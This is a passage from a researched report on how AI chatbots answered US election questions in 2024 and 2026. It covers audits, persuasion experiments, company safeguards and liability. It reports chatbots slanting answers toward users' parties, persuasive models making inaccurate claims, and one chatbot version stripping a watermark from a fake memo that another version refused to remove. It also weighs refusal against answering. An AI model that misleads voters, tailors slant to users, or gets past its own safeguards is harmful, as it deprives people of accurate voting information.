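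For example, if two memory-off answers differed by 0.5 points on average and a memory-on answer differed from a memory-off one by 0.6, the effect would be 0.1 points. The actual effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers also moved toward the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average.

An average shift of 0.1 points is small, equivalent to moving one answer in ten by one point. The difference seemed to come from what an answer emphasized, since ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright. But a slight shift toward a user's own party is hard to notice, because that user is the person least likely to find the answer slanted. The results are preliminary, and they measure slant rather than accuracy, so they don't show whether people with memory turned on got more false answers.

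A field audit also can't show how a chatbot's memory of a user changes its answers. The chatbot might search for different things, find different pages or use the same pages differently. For *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Nick Hagar isolated the last possibility by giving six models a search tool that returned results he had fixed in advance. He added short notes about the user, such as their party or favorite publisher, and ran 3,000 trials with questions about the midterms. Repeating the trials let him separate a note's effect from random variation.

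A note that the user preferred a publisher raised the chance of that publisher appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. Notes that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted citations to the political right. The note about distrust also increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points, although the models varied considerably. The notes were brief and explicit, while a real account's memory mixes politics with recipes and work emails, so ordinary users may well see smaller effects. Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot can cite worse sources because a user distrusts reliable news, even when its search has found good ones.

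The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Gardner reports that when the question repeated an attack on a candidate, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of citations, while partisan outlets, social media and fact-checkers each made up a larger share. Innovating for the Public Good used only attacks on Democratic candidates, so it didn't test whether attacks on Republicans would have the same effect.

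Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III lead MIT's LLM Election Observatory, a public dashboard meant to track how AI systems' answers vary between users and over time (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). Every few days, their team asks several systems a fixed set of questions about subjects including election certification, disputed issues and predicted results, varying the simulated user's location, party and identity. The Princeton team criticizes this kind of audit because simulated users may not get the same answers as real ones. But it is better suited to tracking change than a field audit of 160 people over four days, which can't show whether answers improved between the summer and election day.

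The Observatory's researchers haven't answered that question yet either. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy and were still working out how to analyze the data. But Berinsky advised voters to be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

### Does the GPT-4o mini result still apply?

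The UMass study's conclusion that ChatGPT "largely failed" shouldn't be applied to the ChatGPT of 2026. By June 2026 the free default was GPT-5.5, which passed 89 percent of the English questions in ISD's test using web search. ISD graded strictly and deliberately chose difficult states, so GPT-5.5 is probably more accurate than OpenAI's 2024 models, though nobody has measured by how much.

The faults that Jang and colleagues described have changed unevenly. Hedging about well-known false claims has become rare in most of the models ISD tested. Omission is still common and accounts for more than half of the failures in ISD's English results. Inaccuracy persists, at a lower rate in the best products and a high rate in others. Claude's list of "confirmed" Senate candidates in Wyoming is close to what the study calls bullshit, because the word "confirmed" implies a check that either didn't happen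 or didn't work. The 2024 result is therefore still useful as a list of faults to test for, but it is no longer evidence of how often ChatGPT fails.

The 2024 and 2026 failure rates can't be compared directly because the tests used different questions and graders. GPT-4's error rate was 19 percent in the small January 2024 test, and about one in ten of ChatGPT's voting answers was wrong or outdated in October 2026. These figures suggest progress but don't show how much. It is unclear whether other companies' chatbots became more accurate. Claude was inaccurate in nearly half of its answers in the 2024 test and in a third of its voting answers in Gardner's sample, but the differences in questions and grading could account for much of that gap.

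To measure a trend, researchers would have to ask the same questions over several elections, access the chatbot the same way and use the same grading rules. They would also have to update the correct answers as laws changed. No one can now collect the missing 2024 data, because ChatGPT is no longer available with the model, hidden instructions and search settings it had that October. Audits can also alter the products they measure. Schaul and Duncan noticed that OpenAI and Amazon seemed to change how their chatbots handled voter guides after the Post contacted them, so repeating the test a week later might have found fewer errors without any general improvement in accuracy.

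Two weeks after the election, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions about AI's reliability remained. The 2026 audits could serve as a baseline for tracking change if their organizers ask chatbots the same questions in 2028.

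## Do chatbot answers change what voters believe or how they vote?

Chatbots that researchers instruct to argue for a candidate or a policy can shift people's political opinions. It is much less clear whether ordinary wrong answers have changed anyone's vote. A wrong answer can affect someone's vote only if they ask a chatbot about the election, believe the answer and act on it. Surveys show roughly how many people ask, and audits show how often the answers are wrong. Experiments have tested belief, though mostly with persuasive arguments rather than facts about voting. There is very little evidence about what people do afterwards.

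### How many people ask

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults in mid-October found that 8 percent were using chatbots to find information about the midterms (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The share was 11 percent among adults under 50 and 4 percent among older adults.

According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the survey, 76 percent of these users looked for candidates' positions, 71 percent checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. The share who asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail was also 40 percent, or about 3 percent of all adults. The 3 percent estimate is rough because it rests on only 427 people, a sample with a margin of error of 5.7 percentage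 points.

A survey of 1,568 likely voters for the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation had similar results. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that 11 percent had used an AI tool for election information during the campaign cycle, and 4 percent in the past month. One in five intended to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, according to Xinhua. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) found in May that 15 percent of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. The polls differed in their questions and respondents, but more people seem to have expected to ask a chatbot than had done so by mid-October.

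These figures leave out many people who read AI-written answers in a search engine. About four in ten likely voters in the foundation's survey had gotten election information from an AI search summary, and only 53 percent of them knew that AI had written it. So nearly one in five likely voters had read such a summary without knowing that AI wrote it, and distrust of AI can't have protected them from its mistakes.

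### Do people believe the answers?

Voters say they have little trust in AI. Only 1 percent of those in the foundation's survey called AI tools their most credible source of election information. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports that 9 percent of Americans were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual.

Someone who trusts the county election office most may still believe ChatGPT about a registration deadline, so these numbers don't show that people reject the answers they get. People who ask chatbots about elections probably trust them more than people who don't. Seven in ten of them used a chatbot to check what other sources had told them, which suggests they give its answers some weight. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll, found that 48 percent of adults aged 30 to 49 were comfortable using a chatbot to help them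 choose a candidate, compared with 22 percent of those 65 and older.

Experiments offer more direct evidence. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, published a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-made misinformation that statistically combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, which summarizes the findings, participants in more recent studies rated AI-written misinformation as more accurate and credible than those in earlier studies did. Over the same period, people became more skeptical of false images and videos. Correcting a false claim before people saw it reduced its perceived accuracy by a small to moderate amount.

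The trend for text is worrying because chatbots mostly answer in text. But studies from different years may also differ in their topics and participants, so better AI writing may not be the only cause of the trend. Ratings of accuracy also don't show whether anyone voted differently. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* notes that most research on AI-written falsehoods comes from the United States and Western Europe, and that people in a controlled experiment may behave differently from people scrolling through a social media feed.

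### Chatbots that argue for a side

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published the best-known experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. For the *Nature* study, researchers recruited 2,306 US citizens about two months before the 2024 election. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100, talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, and rated their preference again.

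David Rand, a senior author of both papers, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that the conversations moved people "a couple of percentage points" toward the chatbot's candidate. He considered this substantially larger than the effect he would expect from campaign ads, though not huge. News reports on the study give figures from 1.5 to almost 4 points for people who initially favored the other candidate, and they disagree about which candidate's chatbot was more persuasive.

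The shifts were larger, around 10 points, in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections. Rand suggested in 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that Americans had already heard so much about Harris and Trump that the chatbot had less to add. A test with about 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics produced the largest shift, which fits his explanation. If he is right, chatbots could have more influence in races for minor offices than in a presidential contest.

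Someone who moves from 10 to 12 out of 100 on a rating scale still strongly prefers the same candidate, so a shift in ratings doesn't necessarily change a vote. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the US conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, and that the effects were weaker but still visible a month later. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, said the chatbots made people feel warmer toward the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

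The *Science* study was much larger and tested policies rather than candidates. An earlier version of the paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. A conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

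One month after a nine-minute conversation with GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect. At that rate, a shift of 10 points would shrink to about 4, so a conversation in early October could still have some effect on election day.

### More claims, more mistakes

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims. Across the persuasion strategies they compared, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

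Instructing models to use facts and evidence made some of them more persuasive but less accurate. When the researchers gave this instruction to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 factual claims per conversation, about 30 percent of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims, compared with roughly one in an average conversation.

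Rand's explanation is that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. On this account, false claims are a byproduct of making many claims and don't themselves make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it didn't become more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

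False claims may be no more persuasive than true ones, but Adina Roskies, a philosopher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Scientific American that people are swayed by apparent facts whether or not they are accurate. In all three countries in the *Nature* experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful. Rand thinks the models may have picked up this imbalance from the internet text they were trained on, but the experiments didn't test that.

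### Why answering a question is different

A chatbot told to persuade can choose facts that support its side, leave out the rest and answer each objection. Someone who asks ChatGPT when registration closes usually gets a short answer, and nobody has told the model to favor a side. The *Nature* participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the effects might not carry over to real political settings, according to Nature Asia (2025). People who don't expect persuasion may be less guarded and so easier to influence, but they may also end the conversation after one reply.

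People mostly use AI for practical help, even with politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of real conversations on subjects from taxation to state services, reports that looking for information, writing and processing documents accounted for 89.5 percent of users' political messages.

Practical help can still affect a vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot said it shouldn't tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by his own criteria. It found little about one Senate candidate's views on immigration and avoided assigning her the usual Democratic positions. This was careful, but it gave Johnson a fuller account of her opponent than of her.

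Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a user's existing leaning, so "you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." The Princeton field audit found a small shift of this kind in ChatGPT's answers, but it didn't measure how the answers affected readers.

A chatbot built to inform voters may do better, but the evidence is limited. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested one that helped people explore political positions. Most participants agreed that they understood the political landscape better afterwards (median rating 5 out of 7). But they rated their own knowledge, so we can't tell whether they learned something or only gained the unearned confidence that worries Batista. People who already liked AI reported learning more.

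### The skeptical case

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argued that fears about AI and elections were overblown. Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and the "tech-enabled Armageddon" that one commentator had predicted did not happen. Simon and Altay thought politicians' willingness to lie and break norms mattered far more in those elections than AI did.

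Simon and Altay mainly argue that mass persuasion is difficult with any tool. Voters come to a campaign with party loyalties that often formed early in life, and they judge new claims by those loyalties. More than $15 billion went into the 2024 US election cycle, but studies of campaign advertising generally find small effects. Simon and Altay cite the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who reviewed 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose in general elections. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with only minimal effects.

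Changing what someone believes may not change their vote. Simon and Altay point out that fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs but have a negligible influence on people's feelings about candidates or their voting intentions. A false claim from a chatbot could plausibly have just as little influence on these, even if the voter believes it.

A false claim also has to reach people, and during a campaign it competes with many other messages. People who consume a lot of misinformation tend to seek it out because it suits their views. Misinformation was already plentiful before AI, so a larger supply may make little difference. Most people also aren't especially gullible. In a meta-analysis covering 40 countries and more than 194,000 participants, people were good at recognizing false news and tended to be too skeptical of true news. Few people relied on AI for politics in 2024. In one survey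 that year, 7 percent used it for political news and information, and 27 percent trusted it for that purpose.

Simon and Altay accept that conversations with language models can change opinions, and can reduce belief in conspiracy theories. But they note that participants in the experiments were paid to talk with the model, and models weren't necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. Reaching a large audience this way also cost more than ordinary campaigning. They worry that a focus on AI could distract from older threats, such as efforts to keep eligible people from voting or to intimidate election officials.

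### Does it still hold in 2026?

Guskin and Schreier (2026) reported in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* that 49 percent of US adults had used a chatbot by 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information, but only 13 percent get news from them.

Election use of chatbots doesn't seem to have risen as much as general use. Pew's 8 percent is close to the 7 percent that Simon and Altay cited from 2024, though the two surveys asked different questions. AI search summaries are a bigger problem for the argument about attention, because they reach people who never chose to consult AI.

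*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against the claim that AI is no more persuasive than good human messages. It compared AI systems with several groups of people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. One group was elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

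Much of the AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

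These results show that AI can be very persuasive in a text conversation, but the researchers arranged the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in their 2025 paper that people may not choose to have long political discussions with AI outside a study. This is still the strongest skeptical argument about persuasion.

Simple arithmetic also supports it. Suppose 8 percent of voters consult a chatbot, and one in a hundred of them switches from one major candidate to the other as a result. If they all switch in the same direction, that is 0.08 percent of voters, and the margin between the candidates moves by 0.16 percentage points, which could decide only an extremely close race. If some switch in each direction, the net effect is smaller. An effect this small would be almost impossible to detect in the election results, so the lack of a visible effect in 2024 is good evidence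 against a large influence but not against a small one.

### A missed deadline needs no persuasion

The skeptical arguments apply much less to voting logistics. Party loyalties help people resist arguments for the other side, but hardly anyone has a strong prior opinion about the deadline for returning a mail ballot, and someone who asks for the date wants to use it. Simon and Altay themselves note that people quickly accept plain facts from sources they trust, such as the news in 2022 that Queen Elizabeth II had died.

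If a chatbot gives a deadline that is later than the real one, the voter may miss the real one. For instance, an Arizona voter who relied on the old rule for fixing a mail-ballot signature could have acted two days too late in 2026. A date that is too early usually does no harm, because the voter just acts sooner. But if the false deadline has already passed, an eligible person may give up. Nevada's secretary of state feared this when chatbots left out same-day registration.

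The available figures allow a rough estimate of how many people might be at risk:

lost votes = people who ask × share of misleading answers × share of misled people who lose a vote as a result

The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the 3 percent who asked about voting logistics are about 8 million people. In Gardner's October sample, 5.9 percent of answers to such questions were misleading enough to put a vote at risk. If each person asked one question, nearly half a million people would have received such an answer.

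That is an estimate of people exposed to a risk. The number of lost votes must be smaller, because some of these people can't vote or wouldn't have voted anyway, and others will check the official website, get a reminder from a campaign or hear the right date from a friend. If one in ten lost a vote, the total would be about 47,000; if one in a thousand did, about 470. The surveys and audits don't show which number is closer to the truth. Gardner's questions also came from states with close races, and Pew's respondents may have asked different questions.

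None of the audits or experiments described here links a wrong chatbot answer to a lost vote. The audits examined only the answers, and the persuasion experiments measured opinions and donations. Such cases would also be hard to find from complaints, because someone who misses a deadline may never learn that the chatbot was wrong, and a chatbot company has no record of who voted.

Researchers could look for a link by asking chatbot users to share their election conversations and then checking state voter files, which record whether a person voted but not for whom. They could compare people who got a wrong answer with similar people who got a right one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference in turnout, using the usual statistical threshold, they would need roughly this many people in each group:

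n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average turnout rate and d is the difference to detect. With turnout of 50 percent and a difference of 2 percentage points, n is 16 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or 10,000. The Princeton field audit had 160 participants in total. Since only about 6 percent of voting answers were misleading in a way that could make someone lose their vote, researchers would have to recruit far more than 20,000 chatbot users to find enough who had received such an answer.

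## What would reduce false election answers and the harm they do?

AI companies can try to prevent wrong answers about voting without knowing how many votes are lost because of them. Their safeguards in 2024 were voluntary, and Jang and colleagues concluded that such safeguards were failing. By late 2026 OpenAI was feeding official voting data directly into ChatGPT, which is more promising than the links it relied on in 2024. No US law or bill described here would make a company liable for an unintentional mistake about a deadline.

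### What OpenAI promised in 2024

In its election plan of January 15, 2024, OpenAI (2024) promised that ChatGPT would send people to CanIVote.org, a site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State, when they asked certain procedural questions, such as where to vote. OpenAI also barred developers from using its models to build applications for political campaigning and lobbying, saying it didn't yet know how persuasive its tools could be. It prohibited chatbots that posed as candidates or local governments, and applications that misrepresented who could vote and when.

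Most of these rules restricted what customers did with the technology. The referral to CanIVote.org was the main promise about ChatGPT's own answers to voting questions. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI's model never pointed to the site in a January 2024 test by AI Democracy Projects. The testers used the API rather than ChatGPT, so the result shows that the safeguard didn't extend to other companies' apps built on the same model, not that OpenAI broke its promise.

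After the election, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had directed people to CanIVote.org in roughly 1 million responses in the month before the vote. On election day and the day after, it encouraged people in around 2 million responses to check news sources such as the Associated Press for results. OpenAI also estimated that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden.

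A million referrals is hard to interpret without knowing how many voting questions people asked. It could mean that ChatGPT gave a referral for about nine in ten questions or only one in ten, depending on whether people asked 1.1 million or 10 million. OpenAI didn't report how many people followed the link or how often the rest of the answer was right. Its figures are compatible with the UMass study's conclusion, since a response can include a good link and still give the wrong deadline.

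Voluntary promises are also easy to drop. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, major technology companies pledged to protect that year's elections from deceptive AI. Lawrence Norden, a vice president of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, discussed the pledge in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). As far as he could tell, the website with the agreement had disappeared and there had been no recent reporting on the companies' progress.

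Some companies did less than OpenAI from the start. In August 2024 a group of state election officials asked the social network X to stop its chatbot, Grok, from giving voters inaccurate information. The Brennan Center wrote that Grok had repeated its false claims for more than a week, while other companies were sending voters to sites such as CanIVote.org. It called those referrals "far from sufficient" but an important contrast with X.

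### The companies' policies in 2026

OpenAI announced on October 20, 2026, that Democracy Works' data was available in ChatGPT across languages, with links to official sources for checking the details. It said ChatGPT would show live vote counts from the Associated Press after the polls closed. If the voting data arrived only that month, it came too late for many people who needed to register, because many states close registration about four weeks before the election.

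OpenAI refused political ads and prohibited mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but it let campaigns use its products for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, pointed out that allowing these uses didn't match OpenAI's formal usage policy, which bans any use for political campaigning.

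According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), people who ask about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots on Claude's own website see a banner that points to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service for voters. The model still answers the question, usually with the help of a web search. Anthropic prohibits deceptive campaigns, voter fraud and misleading information about voting, and uses automated classifiers to look for violations.

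Google's approach varies by product. When Bernard tried Google's default search in June, it still left out AI-written answers to election queries, but the Gemini app and AI Mode answered them. Meta's election statement didn't cover safeguards for Meta AI, and Microsoft didn't appear to have updated its commitments from the previous election. Perplexity's election hub, launched in November 2024 with data from the Associated Press and Democracy Works, was no longer active. Bernard found no clear election policy at xAI, the maker of Grok.

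### Answering from official data

A chatbot connected to a voting database has to recognize a question about voting logistics, find out which state or address it concerns, fetch the right record, and report it accurately. When a legislature changes a deadline, someone updates the record, and the chatbot's next answer can be correct without retraining the model.

The evidence for this method is mostly indirect, and it is mixed, as the ISD and Washington Post tests showed. A direct test would compare the same model's answers to the same questions with the database switched on and off, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't report one.

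Anthropic measured whether Claude searches the web when it should. It wrote more than 200 questions about the midterms, each in three wordings, and found that Opus 4.7 searched 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95 percent of the time. But even with search available, Sonnet 4.6 gave passing answers to no more than about two-thirds of ISD's English questions.

The open web is also a risky source during a campaign. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated and had links to Russia. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A database of voting rules would have kept such a video out of an answer about polling hours,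 but it would not help a chatbot answer someone who asks whether the accusation is true.

Official data has its own drawbacks. Democracy Works has to keep checking its records until election day. It supplies OpenAI and also runs the service that Claude's banner recommends, so one mistake in its records could mislead users of both chatbots. Local offices also need staff who can tell the companies about late changes. Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki, whose research Bode and Groome summarize, call for better coordination among election administrators, AI companies and civil society, and for more investment in officials' resources and expertise.

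Government pages can disappear, too. Norden said that many of the broken links in chatbots' answers led to pages from the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and that the Trump administration had taken down a lot of those pages. He didn't know what chatbots should do if a formerly trusted agency began publishing false information. These problems matter less for deadlines and polling places, because state and local offices run elections and publish those details.

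### Sending the voter elsewhere

Referring users to a voting information site takes less work than connecting a chatbot to a database. The company only has to detect a voting question and display a link, and the people who run the linked site keep the rules up to date. States United recommends treating AI tools as a complement to official voter information, and a banner with a link encourages roughly that.

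The chatbot usually answers the question as well as showing the link, which weakens this approach because someone who has just read a clear, confident deadline has little reason to click and check it. Anthropic's sample banner includes a warning that Claude's information may be outdated, which at least gives the reader a reason. Neither OpenAI's report on 2024 nor Anthropic's policy gives the number of people who clicked. The companies could find out by showing the link before the answer to some users and after it to others, then comparing how many opened it.

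If the chatbot only refers voters to an official site, it can't give them a wrong deadline, but they have more work to do. Some will give up, particularly if the site is confusing or isn't in their language. Refusing without a link is worse, because voters also have to find the site themselves.

Whether refusing does less harm than answering depends on how many people give up. If g is the share of voters who lose their vote because the chatbot didn't answer, m the share of answers that are dangerously misleading, and l the share of misled voters who lose their vote as a result, refusal is safer only if:

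g < m × l

In Gardner's October sample, the rate of misleading answers was 5.9 percent. At that rate, if one in ten misled voters lost a vote, about 6 in every 1,000 people who asked would lose one, so refusing to answer would be safer only if it led to fewer than 6 lost votes per 1,000. If only one in a thousand misled voters lost a vote, refusing would have to lead to fewer than 6 lost votes per 100,000. Nobody knows what share of misled voters, or of people refused an answer, lose a vote, but a prominent link to the right election office should lower the share among those refused. As chatbots become more accurate, they mislead fewer people and blanket refusal becomes harder to justify.

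Answering every question isn't a good policy either. In the Columbia University experiment with news articles, ChatGPT Search was the only product that answered all 200 queries, and The Next Web reports that it was completely wrong on 57 percent of them. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37 percent. These figures are from 2025 and concern a different task, but they show that a product that never declines can be completely wrong more than half the time.

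Companies have another reason to avoid refusals. Bernard noted that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for political bias both mark a model down for declining to discuss certain political topics. That makes sense for a debate about taxes, but when a voter asks about a polling place, developers should score a refusal by whether it leaves the voter better informed than the likely answer would.

### Saying "I don't know"

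Abstention is more selective than refusal because the chatbot admits uncertainty only when it lacks good evidence. A voter in a state with clear, well-documented rules still gets an answer. Guessing fell between recent OpenAI models, which suggests that developers can train models to abstain.

Norden wants chatbots to show more of what he calls "humility." As an example, he cited Brennan Center tests that asked chatbots whether images were AI-generated. Most were bad at this and often overconfident. After a California law on labeling AI images took effect on August 2, 2026, Gemini began using the data embedded in image files and improved. It reported what the data showed and told users to look for further sources, without giving a definitive verdict.

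A chatbot could answer voting questions the same way, by giving the deadline it found, naming the page and its date, and warning that it couldn't confirm the rule for 2026. Answers would be longer, and users would have more to check. Because a model can be confident about an outdated rule, abstaining works best when the model also has current data.

### Audits that continue after the election

Repeated independent tests can catch changes that companies don't announce. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) described how the Brennan Center tested AI products between February and August and repeated its image requests in October. ChatGPT had improved and now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, whereas earlier it had occasionally produced realistic fakes. But Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on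 its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

The same tests show why auditors need to try every version of a product. In the first round, one version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark from a fake Homeland Security memo, but the faster version removed it. OpenAI had fixed this by October. These tests involved images, but answers to voting questions could also differ between fast and slow modes.

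Company tests can't replace tests of accuracy if they measure something else. Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, and scored whether they declined the harmful requests and helped with the legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 99.8 percent. A model could score perfectly and still give the wrong deadline for mail ballots. Anthropic has published its method and data for a separate test of political bias so that others can repeat it, and it could do the same for the accuracy of voting answers.

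Auditors also need access to the products people use, as Meta's objection to the 2024 API test made clear. States United tested the free version of ChatGPT and the AI interface that accompanies Google Search, CyberScoop reported. The drawback of this approach is the labor it requires, because someone has to keep accounts in several states, collect the answers, track changes in the law and pay people who know the rules to grade the results.

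Companies could also train their models on an auditor's published questions and improve their scores without improving other answers. An auditor can reduce this problem by publishing only some of the questions. Companies could help even more by sharing anonymized samples of the voting questions people actually ask, though they would have to protect users' privacy. The evidence that audits lead to fixes is encouraging but consists of individual cases, such as Amazon pausing Alexa's voter guides after the Post contacted it.

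### Who could be liable for a wrong answer?

Jang and colleagues call for new forms of accountability because a company that practices generative governance produces the speech itself. The company that runs the chatbot is the most obvious defendant. A business that builds a voting assistant on another company's model might also be responsible, as might a website whose error the chatbot repeated. AI companies have tried to put responsibility on users, as OpenAI did in its 2023 terms, according to the Live Science opinion article *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*.

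In the United States, the first legal question is usually whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 applies. That section prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false polling time on Facebook, Section 230 generally protects Facebook from a lawsuit over the post.

The protection is a poor fit for text that a chatbot writes itself. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider, and a company whose model composes an answer seems to meet that definition. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-generated content might go beyond what the law protects, though his remark was not a ruling.

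Retrieval makes the question of liability harder because many answers fall between quoting a source and introducing a new error. If a chatbot quotes a county website word for word, the county provided the information, so the company has a better claim to protection than it does when the model combines two pages and introduces a wrong date.

Losing Section 230's protection alone wouldn't make a company liable, because the person suing would still need a valid legal claim. Most discussion so far has been about defamation. The Daily Upside (2025) reported that Nina Brown, a media law expert at Syracuse University, expected companies to settle any case they might lose. Settlements compensate some people but give courts few chances to clarify the law.

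Defamation law also can't help a voter who got the wrong deadline, because the mistake doesn't damage anyone's reputation. A company could defend itself after such a mistake by pointing to its warnings that its chatbot can be wrong. In 2025 a Georgia court cited OpenAI's warnings, among other reasons, when it ruled for the company in a defamation case. ChatGPT had falsely connected the radio host Mark Walters with embezzlement.

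A voter would more likely sue for negligence, and would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused a harm that the law recognizes. A 1991 case suggests how difficult that could be. A federal appeals court ruled against two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. It held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts and that product liability law didn't cover the ideas in it. But the judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. A company would compare its chatbot to the encyclopedia. The voter's best reply is that people use an answer about a polling place as pilots use a chart, to get somewhere on time.

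The voter would also have to prove the wrong answer caused the lost vote, and a court would have to decide what one vote is worth in damages. A state attorney general might have an easier case under consumer-protection law, which targets misleading business practices and doesn't always require proof of harm to a particular person. Such a case would be strongest against a company that advertised its voting information as reliable while knowing it was often wrong.

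A stricter approach is to hold companies liable for false claims their AI makes. Live Science reports that on June 9, 2026, a court in Munich, Germany, ruled that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries, which the court distinguished from ordinary search results. Google can still appeal, and the ruling doesn't bind American courts.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment limits how far lawmakers can go. FIRE, a free-speech group, began a panel discussion by asking whether the amendment covers creating and using AI at all. Even if a program has no right to free speech, companies can argue that training and instructing a model involves their own editorial choices, and users have an interest in receiving information. Another objection is practical, since a company that faced heavy damages for every mistake might block all election questions, including those its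 chatbot answers well.

The objection is weakest for plain facts about voting. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court indicated that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A chatbot's mistake isn't intended to mislead, so the remark doesn't settle whether a law could cover it. But a law about wrong dates and places would at least not restrict political opinions. It would be much harder to defend a law that punished hedging or bias, two faults that matter in broader audits, because a court would have to decide which political answers are balanced enough.

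Different courts might also reach different results. A Yale law professor told The Daily Upside that policing AI speech is "not the kind of issue" for different juries around the country to decide. A federal standard would solve that problem. It could, for example, protect companies from liability only if they use current official data and promptly correct reported errors. This would give companies a reason to improve their answers without making them liable for every mistake.

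### What existing laws and bills cover

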